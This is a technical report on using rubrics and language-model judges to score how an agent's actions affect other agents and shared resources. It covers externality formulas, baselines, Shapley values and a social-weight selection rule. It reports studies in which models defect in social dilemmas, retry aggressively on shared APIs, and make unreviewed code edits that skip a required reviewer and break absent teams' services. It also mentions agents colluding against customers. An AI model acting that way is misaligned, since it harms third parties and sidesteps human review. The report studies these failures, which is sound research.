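# Scoring an action's effects on other agents and shared resources with rubrics and language-model judges

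## Background: shared resources, externalities and language models as judges

AI agents built on large language models now often work at the same time on shared resources, such as a data service, a budget or a code repository. An action that serves one agent's task can then interfere with the others' work. One proposal is to score each action for its effect on the other agents and the shared resources, in addition to the usual score for progress on the agent's own task. A language model can score this effect using written criteria. The model is the *judge*, the criteria and scoring instructions are its *rubric*, and the resulting score is a *group-impact score*.

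Suppose five assistants share one API (an interface through which one program requests data or work from another). The provider accepts 60 requests a minute, and each assistant needs 120 successful ones. If they take equal shares, all five finish after ten minutes. If one assistant instead answers every refusal with a burst of immediate retries, the provider responds by accepting only 36 requests a minute until the bursts stop, and the retrying assistant gets 24 of those. It finishes after five minutes and the other four finish after twelve, so it saves five minutes while the others lose eight in total. The throttling causes this loss, because the other four would still have finished at minute ten if the provider had kept accepting 60 requests a minute.

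These numbers are made up, but the problem is real. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared, rate-limited API as its leading example. It also cites crawlers that accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline while competing for training data.

### Payoffs, externalities and social dilemmas

In this report, an *agent* is a language model with tools that chooses its next step in carrying out a task. An *action* is a single step, such as sending a message, calling a tool or editing a file. An agent's *payoff* is how well things turn out for its own task. A *shared resource* is something several agents draw on and can exhaust or degrade. An *externality* is the effect of one agent's action on the other agents' payoffs, compared with what they would have been under some *baseline action*, such as doing nothing or taking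 a usual share. The next section defines it formally. In the API case, with equal shares as the baseline, the externality of aggressive retrying is a two-minute delay for each of four assistants.

In a *social dilemma*, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everybody does so. The standard example is the public goods game. Four players each have one unit, which they can keep or contribute to a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all four, including those who contributed nothing. Each contributed unit therefore returns half a unit to every player, so the contributor loses half a unit and the other three gain one and a half between them. If all four contribute, each ends up with two units. If nobody does, each ends up with one. A player who holds out while the other three contribute gets two and a half, which is why people hold out. With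 64 players, a contributor gets back only about 0.03 of the unit, though the contribution still raises the group's total by one unit.

An agent's success on its own task doesn't show these effects on others. The retrying assistant completed 120 requests without a failure in half the usual time, and an evaluator who ranked the five by speed would put it first. The harm appears only in four other records, which nobody consults when grading the first. Most public evaluations also score an agent only on its own task. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, looked through the hundreds of benchmarks that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and found only two that concern systems of several agents.

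Harm to shared code is harder to add up than delays in minutes. Coding agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of edits into a project's main version. When two pull requests change the same lines, the version-control software git cannot combine them, and someone has to resolve the conflict. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) replayed the merges for pairs of agent-written pull requests that had been open in the same repository at the same time. They found conflicts in 19.8% of 601 pairs from the same agent product and in 41.7% of 115 pairs from different products. They treat these rates as lower bounds because replaying merges only detects clashes in the text. For example, one agent can change a function so that it needs an extra input while another adds a call in the old form. Those edits may merge without a conflict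 but fail to compile, or they may compile but leave two parts of the program relying on contradictory assumptions.

Counting conflicts also gives each one equal weight, although some are much larger than others. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their base branches and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. They excluded requests that maintainers had already merged, so the rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower. The median conflicting request had conflicts in two files, but a minority of very large conflicts raised the mean to 4.36 files and about 540 lines. Even a line count doesn't measure how many hours the repair took, who did the work, or which of the two edits was at fault.

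### How current models behave when the payoffs are explicit

Researchers can avoid all these difficulties by studying games, where a rule fixes what every player gets. Two papers from 2026 take this approach with recent models.

To study much larger groups than earlier work had, Willis and colleagues had a model describe a strategy in plain language and then turn the description into code, which played the rounds in the model's place. Each prompt asked for either a Collective attitude, which puts the group first, or a Selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort to save cost, each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. One was the public goods game. In the collective risk dilemma, the group averts a disaster if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool resource game, players harvest a stock, such as a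 forest, that regrows but can be used up. Games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round.

The study measured welfare as the group's total payoff, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest. In public goods games that mixed Collective and Selfish strategies, welfare among the Claude and GPT strategies collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's strategies did well in that game even when all of them were Selfish, but in the common pool game with 64 players they reached only half the possible welfare even when all of them were Collective.

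The authors then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of better-earning peers, and let this run for 2,000 generations. At the end the populations looked like this:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
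| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Under the game's payoffs, a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores about 24%, so the 23% does not reflect any remaining cooperation. The score is above zero because the worst outcome occurs when some members contribute but the group just misses the threshold. The size of these effects depends on how strongly users chase higher earnings, although larger groups were also at greater risk under the other settings tested. The simulation also leaves out a good deal. The agents had only two actions each and could not talk, and users could switch at no cost. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

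Tewolde and colleagues had six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning) make the choices directly. The models played four dilemmas in every possible match-up, making more than 50,000 decisions. Payoffs are scaled so that 0 is the result when everyone defects (takes the selfish action) and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. In one-off games with nothing added, the average payoff was 0.07. The newer models defected nearly every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it mostly kept its money.

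The paper mainly tested which rule changes would help. Binding contracts, under which players pay each other for particular actions, brought the average to 0.80. A mediator that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it brought 0.70, and repeated play with the same partner 0.59. Reputation helped much less. When partners changed each round and players could see a new partner's record, the average was 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. Similarly, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) studied six games and found that more information among the agents was associated with lower group welfare in every game that involved free-riding or congestion. Letting agents see more of each other is therefore not a safe remedy.

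Every model was prompted to maximize its own points, which in a one-off prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The 0.07 is therefore good evidence about agents whose users tell them to win, but weaker evidence about what the same models would do on an ordinary task without that instruction. Still, many real instructions amount to "get this done as fast as you can", and an agent that retries aggressively is following that kind of instruction.

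### Where a formula is enough

Both papers computed welfare directly from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues did use GPT-5.2 as a judge, but only to mark which of 15 kinds of justification appeared in each agent's reasoning. Determining who had gained or lost didn't require a judge, because the externality can be calculated by subtraction when the payoff rule is known. The API case is nearly as easy. Given the limit, the throttling rule and a log of requests, a short script can calculate each assistant's delay with less compute than a language model and without its errors.

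A repository has no payoff rule. Someone would have to decide how a two-hour merge repair weighs against a feature that ships a day early, and guess at the contradictions that no merge tool detects. A judge substitutes for this calculation, which nobody can do. In *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) likewise computed the group score from a formula in their congestion-game experiments, but propose judges or rubrics for more open-ended settings. They suggest asking a model how an action affects other agents' ability to succeed and what shared resources it uses. So none of these three papers tests whether a judge can estimate an externality. Most of what researchers know about such judges comes from related tasks, like grading text or reviewing an agent's conduct.

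### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, a judge receives one candidate and scores it. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, also describes judges that receive two or more candidates together and rank them or choose the best. For the API case, the candidates might be "retry now", "wait thirty seconds" and "ask for less data". The judge also receives a prompt, which according to *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) typically contains the input, the evaluation criteria and instructions for scoring.

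A rubric defines in advance what the judge should assess and what separates one score from another. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance on each. For retries, a criterion might be "stays within an equal share of the request limit", with one level for always, one for brief excesses and one for exceeding it until the task is done. A judge asked only to rate how considerate an action is from 1 to 10 will still produce a number, but without a definition of "considerate" or of the difference between a 6 and a 7, it may base the score on politeness in one case and on request volume in the next.

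Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce a single overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which break everything down into yes-or-no propositions. Dividing the judgment lets a developer trace a low score to a specific criterion, such as "hinders other agents" or "uses up shared resources".

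A judge can score an action before or after the agent takes it. Beforehand, the judge has only the proposed action and whatever context the prompt includes, so its score is a prediction, but the agent can still choose something else. Afterwards, the judge can also have the *trajectory*, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The trajectory may include the refusals and the throttling notice, which leave the judge less to guess. By then, however, the other four assistants have already waited, and their waiting is recorded in their own trajectories. A score for the final result alone would miss these effects. Chen and colleagues note that rubrics for intermediate steps exist to catch correct answers that a model reached by faulty reasoning. Such rubrics are also needed when an agent finishes a task by depriving other agents of a shared resource.

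### Agreement beyond chance

The usual first check on a judge is to compare its verdicts with a person's. Raw agreement is a poor measure for this when harm is rare, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person marks 15 of 100 actions as harmful to other agents and the judge marks 20, including 10 that the person also marked. Both call 75 actions harmless, so they agree on 85 of the 100. Two raters labeling at random at these same rates would both say "harmful" 3% of the time (0.20 × 0.15) and both say "harmless" 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.85), for a chance agreement of 71%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

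A judge that called every action harmless would also agree with the person on 85 actions out of 100. Its chance agreement would also be 85%, so its kappa would be zero, as it should be for a judge that never detects harm. A kappa of 1 would mean that the two raters agreed perfectly, but both could still be wrong. For example, a person and a model who both read only the retrying assistant's log could wrongly agree that it had done no harm.

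## What a group-impact score should measure

Before anyone can check a judge's score, the externality needs an exact formula. Suppose agent i takes action a instead of a baseline action b, while every other agent does the same as before. The externality of a is then the sum of the changes in the others' payoffs:

E_i(a) = Σ_{j≠i} [R_j(a) − R_j(b)]

R_j(a) is agent j's payoff when agent i takes action a, and the sum covers every agent except i. A negative externality means the other agents lose in total.

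### A worked example

The congestion game of Mumcu and Yilmaz supplies some numbers. Five agents draw on a resource with a capacity C of 20 units. Each agent i picks a demand x_i, and X is the total demand. An agent gains one point per unit it demands, but once X exceeds the capacity, everybody shares the cost of the overload:

R_i = x_i − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

With n = 5 agents and a severity β of 1.6, every agent loses 0.32 points per unit of overload. If all five demand 4 units, they use exactly the capacity of 20 and get 4 points each. If one agent then raises its demand to 8 units, the overload is 4 units and every agent loses 1.28 points. That agent gets 8 − 1.28 = 6.72, a gain of 2.72. The other four lose 1.28 each, so the externality is −5.12 relative to a baseline demand of 4.

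Total welfare falls by only 2.4, because it includes the actor's own gain. The two measures can even differ in sign. Suppose the other four demand 3.5 units each and the agent again moves from 4 to 8. Total demand rises from 18 to 22, which is an overload of 2 units. The others lose 2.56 points in total, but the actor gains 3.36, so welfare rises by 0.8.

Mumcu and Yilmaz use both ideas. Their suggested rubric question is about each *other* agent's ability to succeed, which suggests scoring the externality. But their definition of group welfare includes the actor's payoff, as does the formula for the group score in their experiments. The decision rule already has a private score for the actor's gain, so a welfare score counts that gain a second time. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) avoids this by using the mean reward of everyone except the agent. But a mean doesn't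 reflect the size of the group. If every other agent loses 1.28 points, the mean is −1.28 whether there are four of them or 49, while the sum is −5.12 for four and −62.72 for 49.

Holding the others' actions fixed keeps the definition simple, but real agents react. If the other four respond to the move to 8 by also demanding 8, the overload reaches 20 units and everyone ends up with 1.6 points. Together, those four are then 9.6 points worse off than at the start. Whether the first agent should be held responsible for that whole loss depends on whether its move provoked theirs, which a judge would have to infer from their messages or past behavior.

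### The choice of baseline

Suppose the other four agents demand 6 units each, which already overloads the resource by 4 units, and the fifth agent demands 4. Against a baseline demand of 0, the fifth agent's demand doubles the overload and each of the others loses another 1.28 points, so its externality is −5.12. Against a baseline of 4, its externality is zero. The −5.12 equals the externality of the agent that doubled its demand earlier, although the fifth agent demands less than any other.

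Measuring an agent's resource use against a baseline of zero penalizes it for taking part at all. The usual share seems a better baseline for judging conduct, since an agent has to use something to do its task, but somebody has to decide what the usual share is. If all the agents are wasteful and the baseline is taken from their habits, the score won't count their usual waste against them.

Doing nothing can harm the group. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), the experimenters instruct agents to maximize the group's total revenue, and each agent can send information to others at no cost to itself. Withholding a requested fact has an externality of zero if the baseline is silence, but a negative one if the baseline is a truthful answer, because the group earns less without the fact.

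The choice of baseline doesn't change the order when a judge only ranks one agent's options at a given moment, because any baseline subtracts the same amount from every option. The choice does matter when the score has to fit a fixed scale, when zero stands for "harmless", or when someone compares one agent with another. Using different baselines for different options can also distort the ranking. A judge that compares "retry now" with doing nothing, but "ask for less data" with taking a fair share, can rank the two wrongly even if it estimates both effects correctly.

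### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn from rewards by trial and error, faced a version of this problem long before language-model agents existed. If every agent receives the reward of the whole team, none can tell what its own action contributed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* illustrates this with 168 agents that each choose a night to visit a bar, which is less enjoyable when crowded. An agent that receives the group's reward can hardly detect its own influence among 167 others. A *difference reward* removes much of that noise:

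D_i = G(z) − G(z_−i)

Here G(z) is the reward of the whole system and G(z_−i) is what that reward would be without agent i's contribution. If G is total welfare, D_i is the agent's own payoff plus its externality, measured against the agent's absence. In the five-agent game with the others at 4 units, an agent that demands 8 has a difference reward of 17.6 − 16 = 1.6, and one that demands 4 has 20 − 16 = 4. Both are positive, but the smaller demand scores higher. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that any action that raises D_i also raises G.

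G(z_−i) is the difficult term because it describes something that didn't happen. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) takes it to be the team's reward if the agent had not acted. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a version that substitutes a default action, which requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can restart from a given state. The choice of default can also be problematic, according to the paper. *Aristocrat utility* avoids this choice by averaging over the actions that the agent's current policy would take. This makes sense for learning, but it would be an odd way to judge conduct. An agent that always demands 8 units would have an externality of zero, because its demand would be compared with a baseline of 8 units.

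Difference rewards also don't divide a loss among the agents that caused it. If all five agents demand 6 units each, the overload is 10 units and they lose 16 points in all. If any one of them were absent, the overload would be 4 units and the other four would lose 7.68 fewer points between them. Each agent's externality is therefore −7.68, and the five add up to −38.4, more than twice the loss that occurred.

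*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, divide the total exactly. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change that its arrival makes:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)]

where v is the group's result when only those agents take part. Taking v as the cost of the overload, the first three arrivals add nothing, the fourth adds 6.4 points and the fifth adds 9.6. Each agent comes fourth in a fifth of the orders and fifth in another fifth, so its share is (6.4 + 9.6) / 5 = 3.2 points. The five shares add up to 16.

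Shapley values are suited to dividing responsibility for an outcome among agents afterward. The externality is more useful to an agent choosing its next step, because it estimates what a different choice would change. Calculating Shapley values also requires a result for every subset of agents, or 32 results for five agents and over a million for twenty.

A judge usually has one record of what happened, with no reward function or simulator. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of ways to credit individual steps when training language models, Zhang (2026) proves that such a record can be insufficient to determine even whether an effect is positive or negative. Applied to a shared API, the proof goes roughly like this. An agent retries when the API is quiet and waits when it is busy. The two conditions are equally common, and the log doesn't show the load. Another agent's job succeeds every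 time. The same log is consistent with two possibilities. A retry during a busy spell might have made that job fail, in which case retrying is harmful on average. Or the job might depend on data that the retries fetched in quiet spells, in which case retrying helps.

A judge's answer might still be correct, based on how APIs usually behave, but the log alone would not be enough evidence for it. Zhang treats judges' scores as proxies until someone calibrates them, for example by rerunning the task from the same saved state with a different action.

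### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

The closest precedent for a question about other agents' ability to succeed comes from Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. They gave a learning agent extra reward for the situation it leaves behind. A *value function* V gives the total future reward that someone can expect from a given state. When the agent finishes in state s′, its reward grows by

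γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

P(V) is the probability the agent assigns to each possible value function, γ discounts later rewards, and α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to others. The sum estimates how well others can do from s′.

In another version, for agents that act at the same time, the learner also receives a weighted share of the other agent's reward. Two agents each had to make a box in a factory that required a key, and there was only one key. The second agent followed a fixed script. With no weight on the other agent's reward, the learner left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent couldn't finish and scored −123. With any weight between about 0.011 and 1, the learner returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90. With a weight above 1, it let the other agent go first, which moved eight points from the learner to the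 other agent and left their total unchanged at −58. A score that measures only externality would rate going last above returning the key, even though total welfare is the same.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has a distribution over value functions, and they leave open where a realistic one would come from. A judge has to guess instead what the other agents are trying to do and how much a missing key would set them back. They also note that different agents' rewards can be on very different scales. A judge faces the same problem when it adds up harms as different as a ten-minute delay and a broken test.

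### Whom to count, for how long, and how to add up

The phrase "other agents" doesn't specify how much each agent matters, so the judge has to decide. In another example from *Be Considerate*, one agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the acting agent gives the gardener a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. The weights determine whether protecting the gardener was worth making the third agent worse off.

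Even with equal weights, a total can fail to show who bears the loss. In the same paper, agents leave a doll somewhere for the others to play with. An agent rewarded for the others' average result puts it close to most of them. One rewarded for the worst result puts it where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. One penalized only for making others worse off leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would harm one of them. In the API example, delaying one assistant by seven minutes scores better than delaying four by two minutes each if the rubric adds up the delays, but worse if it uses only the longest delay. A rubric could include both the total and the largest single loss.

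A score can include only the harms that fall within its time horizon. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents share a renewable energy reserve and are instructed only to keep their own operations running. The experiment examines whether they protect present service while drawing the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest. As a made-up example, suppose a reserve of 50 units refills by 10 units a round and a reserve of 30 units refills by 8.4. Drawing an extra 20 units may leave everyone fully supplied this round, but the reserve will refill by 1.6 fewer units in the next. A score that covers only the current round would miss that loss. A longer horizon captures more of the damage but requires more guesses about how the other agents will respond.

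Depletion also raises the problem of double counting. Mumcu and Yilmaz's question covers both the others' success and the resources consumed, and in the five-agent game these overlap completely. The others lose 5.12 points because of the overload, so a rubric that deducts points for both counts the same harm twice. Deducting for consumption can also penalize harmless use. If the others demand only 3 units each, an agent that takes 8 brings the total to exactly 20 and harms nobody. The energy reserve is different, because depleting it causes losses after the round that the judge scores. A separate resource criterion makes sense for these later losses, which the criterion about other agents leaves out.

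### When helping another agent does harm

All of these measures treat a benefit to another agent as good. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested what happens when help for one party can damage another. They built a benchmark, FavorBench, from ten small code repositories. In each, two agents worked on separate tasks with no shared reward. One agent, the requester, needed a change to a file that the other agent owned. The instructions said such changes should go through a reviewer, who was available for two warm-up tasks but not for the ten that counted. The owner could still edit its own file. The paper defines a *favor* as an unreviewed edit that a peer's task needs but the editor's own task doesn't.

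Other teams' services depended on the same files, but those teams had no agent in the conversation. In five of the ten tasks, called traps, the obvious edit broke one of these services and a more careful edit did not. In one trap, a service needed 6 units from a shared capacity pool instead of 2. Raising its allocation alone left less throughput for every unit in the pool. Also raising the pool's declared capacity from 1,200 to 1,680 kept each unit at 120 messages a second, at least nominally. A favor counted as harmful if an absent team's hidden tests failed afterward and passed again once the researchers undid the favor. This amounts to checking whether the favor has a negative externality on that team compared with making no edit.

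The warm-up tasks came in two forms. In one, the requested changes were safe. In the other, they were traps, and the reviewer rejected the harmful edits. The results were as follows:

| Model | Tasks with a favor, safe warm-up | Tasks with a favor, trap warm-up | Harmful favors on trap tasks, safe warm-up | Harmful favors on trap tasks, trap warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 67.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
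| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.4% | 41.8% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 34.0% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Overall, 43.7% of the favors on trap tasks did harm, although a safe edit was always possible. The owners passed 98.2% of their own tasks, and the requesters could almost never pass without a favor. A score based on these two agents' results would therefore have been high for nearly every favor, including those that broke a third team's service. Claude's low harm rate suggests that the harm was avoidable in practice, even though the tests the agents could see still passed after a harmful edit.

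The four models also did favors on 69.8% of tasks in real open-source repositories. That part of the study had no absent teams, so it measured how often agents helped but not whether the help did damage.

Choudhury and colleagues then penalized the GPT agents for harm to the absent teams, using only trap tasks. Both agents lost 10 points for each of those teams' tests that failed, and they saw a record of their penalties. The harmful share of favors fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the favor rate fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Some of the lost help was harmless. In one matched case, the owner had safely extended how long a catalog service kept its logs, but under the penalty it only endorsed the request and left the edit to the absent reviewer. Feedback that traced each failure to a particular edit, with no penalty, reduced the harmful share to 20.7%, and the favor rate rose to 87%. Counting effects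 on outsiders can therefore change what agents do, but in these trials the information about harm came from tests, and a judge's estimate would be less certain.

The study used a judge, GPT-6 Sol, for an easier task than predicting harm. The judge read the messages and edits, then labeled how the owner had responded and whether the requester had asked for the change. Two authors labeled 50 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's answers. Against those labels, the judge's kappa was 0.97 for the owner's response, 0.92 for whether the requester had asked the owner directly, and 0.83 for the type of favor. These results are strong for describing conduct, but they don't measure how well a judge can predict harm, because the study used hidden tests to determine that.

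### Collusion and parties outside the group

Agents can also deliberately benefit each other at someone else's expense. Suppose two sales agents agree to keep their prices high, and each agent's high prices gain the other 10 points but lose customers 15. The externality of each agent's pricing is +10 if the score covers only agents, which makes it look generous, but −5 if the score also covers customers. Choudhury and colleagues distinguish favors from the economic and covert collusion that other researchers have studied. The owners in their study had no such scheme and could expect nothing in return, since only the requester ever depended on the other agent. A score limited to the cooperating agents makes the same error in both cases, because it omits whoever is harmed.

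Cooperation can also come at the expense of the cooperating agents. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated a language model choosing messages to influence 80 agents. Cooperation was highest, at 0.873, when the messages were unrestricted, but autonomy was 0.867. Restricting what the model could send and how strongly it affected the agents lowered cooperation to 0.770 and raised autonomy to 0.985. The paper's overall score is the product of cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, so a gain in cooperation cannot easily make up for a loss elsewhere. The formula for autonomy automatically gives lower values as exposure to the messages rises, so the tradeoff was partly built in. The simulation is a reason to ask how agents came to cooperate, but it is weak evidence about how often language models would cause this kind of harm.

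A group-impact score should ideally count everyone an action affects, including customers and absent teams, but Choudhury and colleagues point out that a system may not know who they all are. They also tested rules that don't require a list of affected parties. Telling requesters to ask only the reviewer reduced the favor rate from 86% to 61%, but the harmful share barely changed, because owners acted on requests they saw in the shared channel. When agents were told to make only the edits their own tasks needed, they did no favors. That rule works even when nobody foresees the harm, but it also blocks harmless favors, and requesters could not finish when no reviewer was available.

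## How the score changes an agent's choice

A group-impact score affects an agent's choice only if some rule uses it. An assistant may correctly estimate that an immediate retry will delay four others and retry anyway, because it has no rule for weighing their delay against its own. Mumcu and Yilmaz propose such a rule, Socially-Weighted Alignment, in which one number, the *social weight* λ, sets how much the effect on the group counts. The rule only changes how a model picks among its options, so the model needs no further training.

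### From candidates to a choice

The agent starts by generating a small set of candidate actions, which can be messages, tool calls or edits. A developer can add a few fixed candidates so that the set always contains some sensible ones. Each candidate a then gets two scores. The private score S_self(a) rates how well the action serves the agent's own instructions and task. The group-impact score S_group(a) rates its predicted effect on the other agents and on shared resources, including such things as the risk of a merge conflict. The agent takes the candidate with the highest value of

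(1 − λ) · S_self(a) + λ · S_group(a)

With λ at 0, only the agent's own task counts. With λ at 1, only the group score does.

The scores can come from the agent's own model, from a separate judge, or from a formula if someone knows the rules of the environment. The rubric question that Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest for a judge begins "How does this action affect each other agent's ability to succeed". They give no scale or scoring levels, so two judges could answer with numbers of very different sizes. This is a serious gap because the rule adds this score to the other one, and the outcome depends on their relative sizes. An agent that scores itself may also rate its own plans too generously.

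### The threshold in the congestion game

The paper's theory uses the congestion game from the worked example, with payoffs in place of judged scores. The private score is the agent's payoff R_i. The group score is average welfare, W/n, which is the mean payoff of all n agents including the actor. Suppose the resource is already overloaded and an agent considers demanding one more unit. Its own payoff rises by 1 − β/n, because it gains a unit and bears its share of the extra congestion. Total welfare changes by 1 − β, a loss whenever β is above 1, and average welfare changes by (1 − β)/n. The extra unit stops being attractive when

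(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in λ gives n − β ≤ λ(n − 1), so the threshold is

λ* = (n − β) / (n − 1)

With five agents and a severity of 1.6, λ* is 3.4/4, or 0.85. The earlier example gives the same answer. When one agent moved from 4 units to 8 while the others stayed at 4, it gained 2.72 points and total welfare fell by 2.4, or 0.48 per agent. The agent is indifferent when (1 − λ) · 2.72 = λ · 0.48, which gives λ = 0.85.

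An agent therefore has to put 85% of the weight on the group before it stops adding to an overload. This threshold is so high because average welfare divides the harm by the number of agents. With 50 agents and the same severity, it rises to 98.8%. More severe congestion lowers the threshold, to 50% with five agents and β at 3.

When total demand is below capacity, an agent above the threshold still has reason to demand more, because an extra unit raises both scores. The total should therefore settle at 20 units, but the theorem doesn't determine how the agents divide them. One agent at 8 units and four at 3 is as stable as five at 4, because in both cases no agent can raise its combined score by changing its demand alone.

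The threshold also works only if the candidate set contains a good option. Suppose the other four agents demand 3.5 units each and the agent considers only 4 and 8. Demanding 8 overloads the resource by 2 units but still gives higher welfare than demanding 4, so the agent chooses 8 at every value of λ. If the set also contains 6, an agent with λ above the threshold chooses 6, which brings total demand exactly to capacity.

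### Who chooses the weight

Mumcu and Yilmaz analyze identical agents, and they set λ themselves in their experiment. In practice, agents on a shared service may have different owners, each with its own view of how considerate its agent should be. The following payoffs apply the paper's formula to this case. Some agents have a weight of 0 and always demand 8 units, the most the example allows. The rest have a weight above 0.85 and divide the remaining capacity.

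| Selfish agents | Payoff of each selfish agent | Payoff of each weighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 6.72 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 4.16 | −3.84 |
| 5 | 1.60 | – |

An owner gains by switching its agent to a weight of 0 whatever the other owners do, but if all five switch, each ends up with 1.6 points instead of 4. Choosing λ is therefore itself a social dilemma. A company that runs all five agents can set the weight for all of them, but separate owners would need an agreement or a rule from the provider. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users copied better-earning peers and cooperation shrank, which suggests the same could happen here without an agreement or rule.

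Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest basing unequal weights on how much damage each agent can do. Designers could give more responsibility to agents with write access to a database, for example, and let read-only agents be more selfish. They leave the analysis of such mixtures to future work.

### The experiment

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the rule with five small language models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. In each run, five agents shared a capacity of 20 units for 20 steps, with β set to 1.6. They varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the overload rate, the share of steps on which total demand exceeded capacity.

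Overload was high at low weights and fell sharply as λ approached 0.85. With some models it began to fall at intermediate weights, while with others it persisted almost all the time until it dropped abruptly near the threshold. The paper attributes these differences to the limited candidate sets and to randomness in the models' outputs. Welfare rose most over the same range of weights. Measuring welfare is a useful check because agents could also have avoided overload by demanding very little, which would have kept welfare low.

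The researchers repeated the test on the Phi model with the severity β raised to 3. The model overloaded the resource at every weight below 0.5 and was consistently safe at 0.5 and above, as the theorem predicts. Overload reduced welfare more than it did at the lower severity, but without overload, welfare was similar in both settings.

No model judged any effects in these runs. The private score was the agent's demand divided by the maximum allowed demand, x_max. The group score came from a formula that first predicts total demand and then the welfare it would produce:

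X̂(a) = a + (n − 1)μ

Ŵ(a) = X̂(a) − β · max(0, X̂(a) − C)

S_group(a) = Ŵ(a) / W_ref, cut off below 0 and above 1

Here μ is a running estimate of the average demand, and W_ref is a fixed reference value, such as the capacity C. (The original formula also adds a tiny constant to W_ref to keep the division stable.) The language models only proposed candidate demands, and nobody asked them the rubric question. The experiment shows that the selection rule can prevent overload when the group score comes from the correct welfare formula, but it doesn't show whether a model's answers to the rubric question would be good enough to do the same.

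### The threshold that the experiment's scores imply

The theorem applies to payoffs, but the agents chose with rescaled scores, and rescaling moves the threshold. Above capacity, one more unit of demand raises the private score by 1/x_max and lowers the group score by (β − 1)/W_ref. Setting the weighted changes equal gives

λ = W_ref / (W_ref + (β − 1) · x_max)

This formula doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows directly from the two scores. The number of agents has dropped out of it, and the maximum demand has come in. Mumcu and Yilmaz give no value for x_max, so the actual threshold in their runs is unknown. With W_ref at 20, some possible values are:

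| Maximum demand | Threshold, β = 1.6 | Threshold, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| The theorem's λ* | 0.85 | 0.50 |

For example, suppose the maximum is 10 and the other four agents each demand 4. Demanding 4 scores 0.40 for the agent itself and 1.00 for the group, while demanding 8 scores 0.80 and 0.88. At λ = 0.8 the totals are 0.880 and 0.864, so the agent picks 4, but according to the theorem it should still prefer 8 at that weight.

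The two formulas agree only if W_ref/x_max equals n − β, which is 3.4 in the first setting and 2 in the second. If W_ref and x_max were the same in both settings, the theorem's threshold was exactly right in at most one. The reported results don't contradict this, because the researchers tested weights only in steps of 0.1, and a drop in overload between 0.7 and 0.8 would also look like a drop as the weight approaches 0.85. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more severe congestion lowers the weight needed, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

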